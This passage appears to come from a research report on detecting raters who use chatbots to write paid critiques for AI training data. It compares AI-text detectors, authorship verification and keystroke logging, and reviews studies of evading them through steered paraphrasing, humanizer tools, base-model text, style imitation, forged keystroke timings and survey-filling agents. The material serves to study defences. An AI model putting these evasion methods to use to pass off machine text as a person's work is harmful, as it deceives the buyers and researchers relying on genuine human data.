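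The calculation assumes that all of a rater's critiques come from one source, so it doesn't hold for a rater who uses AI only sometimes. If he uses a chatbot for a share a of his work, the distance between his critiques and an honest rater's shrinks from TV to a × TV, and the number of critiques needed to tell them apart grows by a factor of 1/a². For a rater who uses a chatbot one time in five, the buyer needs 25 times as many. In the example, this rater would collect 8.4 flags on average and reach the limit of 12 about one time in seven. Lowering the limit to 8 would catch him about 60% of the time, but also about 1% of honest raters. Even after catching him, the buyer wouldn't know which of his 300 critiques the chatbot wrote.

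Honest raters' flags aren't independent either, because someone who writes formulaic prose tends to do so in every critique. The detector's 1% false positive rate might mean that 5% of honest raters have a fifth of their critiques flagged and the other 95% have none. Each of those flagged raters would collect about 60 flags, twice as many as a rater who always uses a chatbot. Collecting more critiques would only make the buyer more confident in a wrong conclusion. The buyer can correct for this by comparing each rater's critiques with ones the same rater wrote under supervision.

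Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a second theorem, for texts that depend on one another, but it requires more texts and still assumes that they all come from one source. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that the many-samples result assumes that both distributions are known. A buyer with ten thousand contractors doesn't know how each of them writes.

### Rewriting that targets detectors

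Sadasivan and colleagues explain why paraphrasing helps AI text evade detection. People can express a thought in many ways, and an AI model tends to use only some of them. A detector learns to recognise the wordings the model favours, so a paraphrase that uses others can escape it. If the detector flagged those too, it would also flag text written by many people. In the researchers' 2023 tests, an OpenAI detector with a 1% false positive rate caught 100% of AI text before paraphrasing and 60% after.

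Most paraphrasers are AI models with characteristic wordings of their own. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found that a plain paraphrase by a newer model could make AI text easier to detect, raising the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a likelihood method, from 0.67 to 0.87. They then used a detector's scores to steer the rewriting. At a false positive rate of 1%, this reduced detection by an average of 87.88% across eight detectors, two of which look for watermarks.

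The average is a relative fall, and several of the detectors had low detection rates to begin with. RADAR, for example, had detected only 12% of the original AI texts. The fall from 77% to 14% for MAGE, the strongest detector that doesn't rely on watermarks, is more informative. GPT-4o rated the quality of the steered rewrites at 4.5 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the 4.8 it gave plain paraphrases.

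The attack used one detector for guidance and still worked on the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors come to model human writing in similar ways, so a text that passes one tends to pass the rest. If they are right, a buyer who pays for three detectors gets much less evidence than three independent tests would provide.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small paraphrasing model, rewarding it mainly for rewrites that two detectors classified as human-written. At a false positive rate of 1%, the average catch rate of four detectors fell from 45% to 2.4%, although two of them were not used in training. But the rewrites were poor. An AI judge rated their quality 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for plain paraphrases. An automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other gave an average score of 0.32, compared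 with 0.97 for plain paraphrases, so many rewrites had probably changed the meaning.

Neither study tested a commercial detector, and one of the four detectors in Ranganath and Ramesh's test was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested StealthRL against GPTZero and Pangram and found that it could not both evade detection and preserve meaning well enough to be useful. The results on open detectors therefore probably overstate the risk to a buyer who uses a current commercial one.

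### Text from base models

Xu and colleagues also found that the commercial detectors can mistake a base model's text for human writing even when no one is trying to evade them. A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, before the post-training that turns it into an assistant. They had the base and assistant versions of the same small Llama model continue opening sentences written by people, then ran the detectors on the continuations. On average, GPTZero rated the base model's text 97% likely to be human and Pangram rated it 99% likely, compared with 30% and 17% for the assistant's text.

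The likely explanation is that detectors have learned to recognize the habits of assistants. A base model is trained to predict what people wrote, so its output moves closer to human text and TV falls. Post-training rewards other things, such as answers that raters prefer, and the model picks up habits that people don't share, including frequent use of headings, lists and bold type. A classifier trained on human and chatbot texts can separate them by these habits without learning anything about machine-written text in general. If this explanation is right, the detectors used to check raters depend partly on habits that earlier raters' choices trained into the chatbots.

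A control experiment supports this. When Xu and colleagues trained the assistant further on ordinary web pages, its text regained much of its human appearance. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also compared how base models and their assistant versions continued the same human-written openings. The assistants' text had less in common with a large collection of existing text, and detectors flagged it more often.

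Base models are hard to use for cheating because they continue a text instead of following instructions. Xu and colleagues got around this by turning them into paraphrasers. Each round of rewriting made AI text look more human, but the meaning gradually changed. One example is a news story that mentions criticism of the London police in 2016. After ten rounds, both detectors rated the story as certainly human-written, but the date of the criticism had changed to November 2018. The AI judge still gave the rewrite 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning.

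Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, largely avoided this damage. They had a capable AI agent assemble its answers mostly from passages a base model had produced. On average, Pangram 4 attributed 77% of the agent's normal output to AI, but only 24% of its assembled output. The assembled answers were no worse on tasks that required following instructions or sticking to a given document, and on fiction and health questions they generally kept more than 90% of the agent's normal score. The main drawback was that each answer cost up to 30 times as much as normal.

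A critique must stick closely to a given text, so the method might work well for a dishonest rater. According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram's technical report places base-model text outside the scope of its detector. This is reasonable for most of Pangram's customers, because few people write with base models, but a certificate seller has to consider the few who would.

### Commercial humanizers

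Most raters who want to evade a detector would probably pay for a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions of their abstracts through one called Undetectable AI. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero then missed between 96.0% and 98.5% of them, at thresholds where neither had flagged any of the older human abstracts.

A certifier can often check one detector's verdict against another's, but the humanizer also made this check much less useful. For the older abstracts and their rewrites, the rank correlation between the two detectors' scores fell from 0.72 to 0.10.

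| Method | Detector | False positives | AI text caught before | AI text caught after | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered paraphrasing (Cheng and colleagues) | MAGE | 1% | 77% | 14% | 4.5 out of 5 |
| StealthRL (Ranganath and Ramesh) | Average of four open detectors | 1% | 45% | 2.4% | 2.5 out of 5 |
| Base-model passages (Dhingra and Pruthi) | Pangram 4 | Vendor's setting | 77% | 24% | Mostly above 90% of the original score |
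| Undetectable AI (Karr and colleagues, older abstracts) | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 81% | 1.5% | Not tested |
| Undetectable AI (Karr and colleagues, older abstracts) | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 56% | 4.0% | Not tested |

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts were still correct. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested this for 11 commercial humanizers on blog posts, business emails, news articles and similar texts, using a program to check whether numbers, names and passages in quotation marks had survived. Each tool altered at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Each tool's figure comes from at most 20 documents, so the differences between tools are uncertain.

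Wang and colleagues found only weak evidence that the tools that evade detectors best do the most damage to factual accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and evasion was −0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so a cheating rater can't reliably protect the facts by choosing a less evasive tool.

The damage to quotations could help a buyer. Critiques often quote the chatbot's answer, and none of the 11 tools kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted passages word for word. The buyer has the original answer and can automatically check the quotations against it. A misquotation doesn't prove cheating, since people misquote too, but it makes the critique less useful whoever wrote it.

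### What retraining can fix

Undetectable AI did far worse in Wang and colleagues' audit than in Karr and colleagues' study. In the audit, from October 2026, seven commercial detectors rated its output only 13% likely to be human on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different settings, but most likely detectors had become better at recognising the tool's output. The most evasive humanizer in the same audit averaged 96%, so a customer of Undetectable AI could switch to that one.

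General-purpose models may be able to tell humanized text from human text without special training. Wang and colleagues showed a model called Jev passages from US federal agencies and asked who had written each one. With the false positive rate set at 5%, Jev caught 57% of the humanized passages, while four older detectors caught between 5% and 20%. The humanized passages therefore still differed from human writing. But at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

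Training a detector against one attack doesn't necessarily protect it against another. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser, caught slightly more AI text after plain paraphrasing, but steered paraphrasing cut its catch rate from 12% to 4%. On Wang and colleagues' humanized passages, it caught 5% at a false positive rate of 5%, no better than flagging texts at random.

Detectors that become better at spotting paraphrase may also flag honest writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) paraphrased human texts as well as AI ones. At thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%. A rater who used a paraphraser to tidy up her own critique would also risk being flagged, even if the buyer's rules allowed help with wording.

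Base models are the hardest case for retraining. Dhingra and Pruthi urge vendors to add base-model text to their training data but don't test whether this would work. The theorem may eventually matter in practice here, because a base model's output gets closer to human text as the model improves. Dhingra and Pruthi consider it unclear whether the two will remain separable as models grow.

Buyers have one advantage over cheating raters. A rater can test his critique against current detectors before he submits it, but he can't change it afterwards. A buyer who keeps the critiques can run them through newer detectors and remove any they flag, though by then a reward model may already have been trained on those critiques.

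## Identifying a known writer by style

A buyer who employs the same raters for months can use each rater's earlier writing, which a general detector ignores. If a critique reads unlike anything its supposed author has written, somebody else or a chatbot may have written it. Authorship verification means deciding whether the author of a set of known texts also wrote a questioned text. It could expose a nurse who lets a friend use her account, which no detector of AI text can do. It might also catch AI critiques that a detector misses.

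The method comes from forensic linguistics, which dealt with human impostors before language models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists could still tell their writing apart because the two used semicolons in different grammatical roles.

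### From texts to a score

A verification program first turns each text into measurements. Some programs count function words, such as "of", "but" and "which", which people use no matter what they are writing about. Others compare short sequences of words or characters. N-gram tracing, as Zeng and Nini apply it, lists every run of nine characters in each text and calculates what share of the shorter list also appears in the longer one.

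Two texts about the same laptop will share many such runs, even if different people wrote them. Zeng and Nini therefore replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels before using the simpler methods. A buyer of critiques would have to do something similar, since a person and a chatbot criticising the same answer will use much of the same vocabulary.

LambdaG, a method that Nini, Halvani and Graner (2024) proposed in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, compares the candidate's grammar with other people's. It estimates how likely the candidate is to use each function word or grammatical pattern in a given context, and makes the same estimate for a reference population. The score is

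λ = log P(text | candidate's grammar) − log P(text | population's grammar).

Suppose a rater often ends her sentences with "which is why" and a reason. If her model gives "which" a 6% probability at some point and the population's model gives it 2%, that word adds log 3, or about 1.1, to her score. A word lowers her score if her model gives it a lower probability than the population's model does. Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on twelve datasets, where it outperformed seven other methods, including several neural networks.

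LUAR is a neural network that learns what to measure in a text. It converts the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same person get similar embeddings and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so a distance of 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

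### Two reviews on the LUAR scale

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured LUAR distances between Amazon reviews of about 700 words each, from a pool of 2,144 reviewers. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. Distance distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.961, and the best threshold was 0.265.

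Suppose we know that a reviewer wrote a kettle review, and two more reviews arrive from her account. The one about a tent is at a distance of 0.21 from the kettle review, and the one about a printer is at 0.34. The tent review falls within the threshold for attributing it to her, and the printer review falls outside it.

A threshold treats distances of 0.26 and 0.27 as opposite results, although they are almost the same evidence. Forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurement is if the same person wrote both texts than if different people did. Gupta and Ishihara's figures allow a rough estimate if the distances for each kind of pair follow bell curves of equal width. (That assumption implies an AUC of 0.959, close to the measured value.)

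| Distance | Verdict at the threshold | Estimated likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (tent) | Same writer | 13 |
| 0.26 | Same writer | 2.3 |
| 0.27 | Different writer | 1.6 |
| 0.34 (printer) | Different writer | 1/7 |

The buyer has to combine this ratio with how likely she thought the review was to be genuine before the test. If nine in ten reviews from such accounts are genuine, the odds that a review is genuine start at 9 to 1. For the printer review they fall to 9 to 7, so the account holder probably wrote it even though it failed the test. Under the same assumption, the threshold would reject about one in six genuine reviews. The best detectors wrongly flag far fewer human texts than that, so a single comparison of this kind can't justify an accusation.

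The ratio also doesn't quite fit the buyer's question, because it compares the account holder with another human reviewer and she mostly suspects a chatbot. She would have to recalculate it using critiques written by chatbots, preferably in imitation of her raters.

### Imitation by prompting

A cheating rater has an advantage over Jamie Starbuck because he needs to imitate his own style. He can paste his old critiques into a chatbot and ask for a new one like them. Gupta and Ishihara tested this approach with six models from late 2025. They chose the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike, showed each model three reviews by one of them, and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. One prompt gave brief instructions, while the other described what to imitate and forbade copying.

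For five of the models, between 0% and 3% of the imitations came within 0.265 of the real reviews. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, with 29% under the brief prompt and 36% under the detailed one. Gupta and Ishihara then checked for copying. Gemini's imitations contained 743 exact sentence matches with the examples under the brief prompt, and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. Real reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches with one another. One near copy repeated a complaint about convincing Fitbit to add something, but replaced "Fitbit" with "the developers". Much of Gemini's apparent success therefore came from reusing the reviewers' own sentences. A buyer who keeps each rater's old critiques can check new ones for reused sentences, as long as she allows for honest raters who repeat themselves.

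The 0.265 threshold was also loose for these reviewers, whose own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. A threshold set for each reviewer could be much stricter and would probably have stopped more of the imitations. But for five of the six models, the imitations came closer when a reviewer's own reviews were more alike. How much the reviewer's style differed from other people's made no reliable difference. So the raters whose writing is easiest to verify may also be the easiest to imitate.

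Zeng and Nini ran a broader test with an older model, GPT-4o. The model rewrote emails, text messages and tweets to sound like particular people, under four prompting conditions. These ranged from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them. Six verification methods, including n-gram tracing, LambdaG and LUAR, rejected most of the imitations, and no prompting method was consistently better than the others. One neural network, AdHominem, often gave nearly inconclusive results. The content varied little, because every imitation within a genre was a rewrite of the same source text.

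LUAR and another neural network, STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR correctly rejected at most 59% of the real emails by other people, a poor result for a test of identity. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, who tended to repeat themselves. They suggest that LUAR and STAR may partly be detecting AI text. If so, removing the typical features of AI text from an imitation could defeat both an AI detector and an authorship verifier.

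*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers. Each model received five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer, and was asked to write that text. Verifiers then compared each imitation with the original and accepted nearly all the imitated news articles and emails. This seems at first to contradict the earlier results, but the verifiers also accepted most of the news articles and emails that the models wrote from the summary alone.

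| Genre | Accepted as the writer's, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

A model that has never seen a journalist's writing can't be imitating her style, so the verifiers were probably responding mostly to content, which the summary had supplied. Wang and colleagues also found that raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. The blog results, where content helped least, are closer to those of Gupta and Ishihara. All three studies suggest that models rarely reproduce an ordinary person's style from a few samples in a prompt.

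### Stronger attacks

More elaborate rewriting can work much better, at least against one verifier. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on a neural network based on the BigBird model. The hiding attack paraphrased a text to stop the verifier from recognising its author, and succeeded up to 83% of the time on fan fiction and 92% on celebrities' tweets. In the impersonation attack, a small open model described the target's style from a few stories, then rewrote other people's stories to match it.

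Impersonation is the attack that matters for a cheating rater. Its success rate reached 78% for one of five fan-fiction authors, but averaged 50% with one model and 55% with a larger one. The rewrites could also be crude. One turned a third-person sentence about a character knocked down by someone's wings into a first-person outburst that began with "Holy crap". A buyer would probably notice a critique written in that style.

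Even so, a 50% success rate is far above the 0% to 3% that most models achieved in Gupta and Ishihara's test. Strategy explains part of the gap, since Alperin and colleagues built a procedure for extracting and transferring style instead of relying on one request. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because one of Zeng and Nini's prompts also had GPT-4o write its own detailed instructions from the target's samples, and that didn't help. Alperin and colleagues tested only one verifier, on texts of about 250 tokens, and short texts give a verifier less evidence. They also counted only pairs that the verifier had judged correctly before the attack, so their success rates don't measure the share of all imitations it would accept.

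None of these attackers tested several drafts against the verifier and kept the best one, as the steered paraphrasing in the previous section did with detectors. A rater could do this with LUAR, which anyone can download. If each draft had an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one of 50 drafts would pass 78% of the time. Drafts written by one model for one rater would resemble each other, so the actual gain would be smaller, but success rates for single attempts still understate how often a rater who tests many drafts could pass.

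Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a prompt containing writing samples leaves the model's trained habits in place. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short excerpts. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose.

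Pangram flagged 97% of the imitations that models wrote from prompts, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models (presumably one of 30, since each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt). The fine-tuned models' texts also had fewer clichés and other traits of AI writing. Readers compared these texts with imitations by graduate students of creative writing, and the study estimates that readers with that training would pick the AI version as closer to the author's style 74% of the time.

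These results do not show that fine-tuned imitations can pass a verifier. Chakrabarty and colleagues used human readers and AI detectors as judges, and the readers only had to pick the better of two imitations, whereas a verifier checks whether a text is close enough to the author's real work. Still, fine-tuning removes the kind of AI habits that may have helped LUAR and STAR reject GPT-4o's imitations, so the GPT-4o results probably don't carry over to a fine-tuned model.

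At a median of $81 per writer, the cost would not deter a determined cheat, but having too little writing to imitate might. The reported costs imply that the writers' works ran from about one million to eleven million tokens, whereas 300 critiques of 100 words each come to about 40,000. Within the tested range, more text did not improve the imitations, but nobody knows whether that holds for a collection so much smaller.

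### What verification requires from the buyer

Verification requires reference samples that the rater is known to have written. If he has used a chatbot since his first day, his old critiques reflect the chatbot's style, so the verifier will accept his next AI critique and may reject one he writes himself. The buyer therefore needs samples written under supervision, and they should be critiques because people write differently in other genres. *Keep It Private* (2024) describes a 2022 authorship verification competition, with texts of varied types and lengths, in which many of the entries did worse than a simple comparison of character sequences.

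Each questioned text also has to be long enough. Alperin and colleagues chose 250 tokens because earlier research had found it was the minimum for such tests, and many critiques are shorter. A buyer can pool several critiques by the same rater. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used LUAR to identify the author of blog posts from 20 candidates, and it was always right once it had eight posts. But as with pooled detector results, the verdict then covers the whole batch, so a match could hide a few AI-written critiques.

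A permitted writing assistant can make an honest rater unrecognisable by style. In a larger test with 50 bloggers, LUAR named the right author for 81.5% of the original posts, but only 15% after an AI model had rewritten them to be clearer and more professional. On workplace emails, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. Most of the loss remained when the model was told to preserve the author's voice. Pooling more posts helped, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50%.

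A conventional grammar corrector had a much smaller effect and lowered LUAR's score on the blogs by 15 percentage points. A buyer who wants to use verification could therefore allow grammar correction but ban rewriting. If she allows rewriting, she can't treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) raises the related concern that AI revision may change the features stylometry relies on without leaving a visible trace.

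Writers can't easily restore their own style to an AI draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like themselves. The editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by LUAR. But the edited texts were still closer to AI writing, and to other participants' edited drafts, than to the same person's unaided writing. The participants nevertheless thought that the edited texts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. Raters can therefore sincerely say that a critique sounds like them when a verifier would not match it to their style.

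A rater's unaided style may also drift towards that of the chatbots he reads all day. His new critiques would then match his old samples less well and might look more like a chatbot's. The buyer can limit this problem by collecting new supervised samples from time to time.

Even a perfect verifier could only show who worded a critique, so it would pass a rater who puts a chatbot's judgment into his own words. Much preference data also has no wording for a verifier to measure. A rater who reads two answers and clicks A leaves the same label as one who clicks A because a chatbot told him to.

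## Recording the writing process

Process recording logs what happens in the editor as a rater writes a critique, including hesitations, deletions and additions that don't show in the submitted text. A detailed log contains the time each key is pressed and released, the position of the cursor, and every deletion, insertion and paste. Some systems also save drafts at intervals. A program can use the logged events to identify the rater's pauses and bursts (runs of typing between pauses, usually defined as two seconds or more) and calculate how much of the typed text the rater later removed.

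Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that nobody can extract a keystroke log from a finished document. A buyer who wants this evidence must have the recorder running before the work starts, and so can't get it for critiques already in the database.

### Why composing should differ from copying

The obvious way to defeat a recorder is to retype a chatbot's critique (copy-typing). A log can reveal copy-typing only if it leaves different traces from composing.

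Composing and copying are likely to produce different typing patterns. People who are composing have to decide what to say, find words for it and judge the result, so they tend to pause before sentences and difficult phrases and go back to change earlier passages. People who are copying only have to read a few words, remember them and type them. Suppose a chatbot has misdated a treaty. A rater who is composing might type "The answer is wrong about the treaty", stop for four seconds, delete everything after "answer", and write "misdates the treaty by ten years". A rater copying the finished sentence would probably type it from left to right and correct only typing errors.

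Davalos and Zhang (2026) report in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* that Crossley and colleagues used such differences in 2024 to tell authentic essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. The transcribed essays were typed in long, steady bursts, with short pauses and few revisions. But the transcribers had agreed to copy essays for the study, so they had no reason to disguise the copying.

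In March 2026 work on cognitive signatures, Condrey tries to measure the link between thought and timing directly. The method scores each word for complexity, for example by how improbable it is given the two words before it, and then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the lengths of the pauses before the words. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more complex a word was, the longer the pause before it. Condrey reports typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for transcribing. These ranges come from different datasets, so differences between the people and their tasks may explain part of the gap.

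Condrey also trained a classifier on seven measures of timing, one of which approximated this correlation, and tested it on 4,971 writers, where its AUC was 0.83. If the scores for genuine and fake writing follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches only about 11% of fakes at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The two most useful measures were how much the intervals between keystrokes varied and how each interval related to the next, and neither took the words into account. The fakes were pasted text and three kinds of imitated timing. Condrey doesn't describe any of them as the work of people retyping essays, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect copy-typing.

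Condrey accepts that someone could pass by rehearsing a text. He estimates that rehearsing 1,500 words would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing them, which would remove the incentive to cheat. At the same rate, a 100-word critique would take two to four minutes to rehearse, which would deter a rater much less.

### Testing the rhythm alone

Two months earlier, Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, had attacked detectors that rely only on timing. The simplest of their measures is

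δ = σ / μ,

where μ is the mean interval between keystrokes and σ is the standard deviation of the intervals. Suppose five successive intervals last 100, 100, 100, 100 and 600 milliseconds. Their mean is 200 and their standard deviation is also 200, so δ is 1. A script that types at intervals of 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 milliseconds has a δ of about 0.13.

In Condrey's data, δ averaged 0.987 for 13,000 human sessions and 0.151 for 5,000 sessions of simulated automatic input. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly. The margin may be narrower than the averages suggest. Condrey describes the automatic intervals as evenly spread between 30 and 80 milliseconds, and such intervals should have a δ of about 0.26.

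The threshold failed to detect copy-typing. Condrey applied it to 34 sessions in which students had retyped AI-written essays, and all 34 passed, because people type with an uneven rhythm whether or not the words are their own. Their δ averaged 0.991, and the lowest value was 0.703. With so few sessions, the true pass rate could be as low as 90%.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Condrey also tested three programs that generate human-looking timings. The most sophisticated was a neural network.

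| Threshold for δ | Honest sessions rejected | Neural-network forgeries passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.60 | 1.3% | 85.6% |
| 0.70 | 5.9% | 74.0% |
| 0.80 | 16.3% | 59.0% |
| 0.90 | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% | 31.2% |

A threshold of 0.80 stops nearly all the forgeries from the two simpler programs. But a buyer who received 9,000 honest critiques would reject about 1,470 of them and still accept most of the neural network's forgeries. The buyer would reject copy-typists less often than honest writers. Copy-typists' δ values had almost the same average but varied less, so if they follow a bell curve, only about 6% would fall below 0.80.

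AI help doesn't reliably lower δ either. Condrey examined sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. People who accepted at least half of the suggestions averaged a δ of 1.25, compared with 1.17 for the rest.

Condrey also gives a proof that timing carries no information about whether a person composed or copied a text. The proof assumes that the intervals between keystrokes depend only on the characters and the typist's motor habits, which rules out pauses for thought. He calls this assumption idealised and cites evidence against it. In studies of short, fixed phrases, the average δ for composing and copying differed by 1.28 standard deviations, so the best threshold would be wrong 26% of the time. For the students' essays, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations, and the best threshold would be wrong 47% of the time. Both error rates assume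 normal distributions and equal numbers of composers and copyists. δ is therefore nearly useless for detecting copied essays, but the proof doesn't show that every other use of timing must fail.

### What δ leaves out

The students' sessions come from a dataset that other researchers built to detect copying. They first used it in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), where a neural network distinguished unaided from AI-assisted writing with 75% to 86% accuracy. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025), Mehta, Kumar and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.91 at distinguishing retyped ChatGPT answers from the students' own. The logs therefore seem to contain evidence of copying that δ discards.

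Mehta and colleagues' classifier used the timing of individual keys and pairs of keys, the length of typing bursts and the number of backspaces per sentence. But it also used counts of spelling mistakes, nouns and other features of the text, so its results may partly reflect the style of ChatGPT's prose. Because every student wrote unaided in the first session and copied in the second, practice could also explain some of the difference in typing.

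| Study | What people did | What the detector used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley and colleagues | Retyped essays | Timing and revisions | 99% accuracy |
| Mehta and colleagues | Retyped ChatGPT's answers | Timing, revisions and text | F1 of 0.91 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Reworded ChatGPT's answers | Timing, revisions and text | F1 of 0.76 |
| Condrey | Retyped AI-written essays | δ alone | Caught 0 of 34 |

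The results in the table are compatible. Condrey set his threshold to tell people from machines, which it did, while the more successful detectors used richer measurements and learned from examples of copying. None of these studies tested a copyist who was trying to avoid detection. A rater whose pay depended on this might pause and revise on purpose, and nobody knows how much that would reduce the 99%.

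Mehta and colleagues asked another 90 participants to put ChatGPT's answers into their own words. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.76, although a neural network reached 0.87 on the same sessions. Detectors also transferred badly to new data. When the researchers trained the classifier on two older datasets and tested it on the ChatGPT sessions, it put nearly all of the sessions into the same class.

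Condrey's two papers give conflicting accounts of this research. In January he wrote that earlier detectors had faced only pasted or automatically injected text, so their high accuracy showed only that somebody was typing. In March he cited Mehta and colleagues' F1 scores above 0.97 as evidence that detectors can recognise composition. The January account is wrong, because the students did retype ChatGPT's answers by hand. The March account is too generous, because those scores depend heavily on older datasets without AI text. In one of these datasets, the copied passages all came from a single speech by Steve Jobs, so a classifier that measures the text could learn to recognise the speech.

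Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this field, and his January paper criticises methods that compete with the kind he proposes. Mehta and colleagues give some independent support to his findings on forgery, but no independent team appears to have tested his cognitive-load measure. Condrey treats all 13,000 of his human sessions as free composition, but Mehta and colleagues report that participants in the dataset that was his main source also retyped their own earlier texts.

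Short texts are a further obstacle. Condrey calculates that his measure separates composing from transcribing very reliably in documents of more than 1,500 words. Mehta and colleagues' classifier analyzes 1,000 keystrokes at a time, but a 100-word critique takes only about 600. A short critique may also need no revision, and a rater who thinks it through before typing could appear to be copying.

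### Forged timings

Five classifiers, each trained on seven measures including δ, labeled Condrey's forged timings as human at least 99.8% of the time. They were trained only to separate human input from crude automatic input, with no forgeries in the training data. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the attack works when it is new, and a defender who has studied it may do much better.

Mehta and colleagues found this with forgeries of their own. Two of their three detectors missed between 93% and 97% of the forged sessions at first, then caught all of them after retraining. The third, a neural network that reads keystrokes in sequence, caught all of them without retraining. The researchers caution that these results hold only for the forgery method they used. Condrey expects forgers to remove the flaws that make current forgeries detectable.

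A buyer can also try to stop false keystrokes from entering the log. Mehta and colleagues assume a controlled platform on which students can't tamper with the logger, and Condrey says that the locked-down browsers used in exams block forged timings. But many raters work at home on their own computers. Software that types out a finished text at a human-looking pace is sold openly, so a dishonest rater needs no technical skill to fake a log. Cryptography can protect a log from later changes, but it can't stop false keystrokes from being recorded in the first place.

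### Pasted text and AI agents

Keystroke recorders work best against people who don't try to imitate the process of writing. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed logs from 928 paid participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies. Its tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then checked the keystrokes for each flagged answer to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that suggested help from AI or another outside source. Keystroke logs are stronger evidence than a text detector's score, because nobody can type a 600-character answer with 20 keystrokes. But the logs don't show where the text came from, and an honest rater may have pasted in a critique he drafted in another program.

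Typing records can also expose AI agents that fill in forms by themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for too few keystrokes, suspicious pasting, and typing that was unusually fast or even. The test flagged none of 211 people who took a survey in person, which rules out a false positive rate above about 1.4%. It flagged every commercial agent that worked from general instructions. When people assisted the agents, ChatGPT Atlas passed the test in more than a third of its runs.

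Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent, giving the expert full knowledge of their tests and the chance to practise on them. The typing test never flagged this agent. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per run, while participants earned $1. The time and expense discourage people from using such an agent on a survey that pays $1, but they would matter less to someone who could earn an expert's fee for each critique.

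Davalos and Zhang asked whether logs can distinguish ordinary AI help from wholesale delegation, in which someone pastes AI output and edits it lightly. They used 1,447 writing sessions with GPT-3 suggestions and 219 programming records. In the writing sessions, AI text was added in pieces averaging 68 characters, compared with 36 for the writers' own text. In the programming records, recording intervals that contained AI code added an average of 188 characters, compared with 51 for the other intervals.

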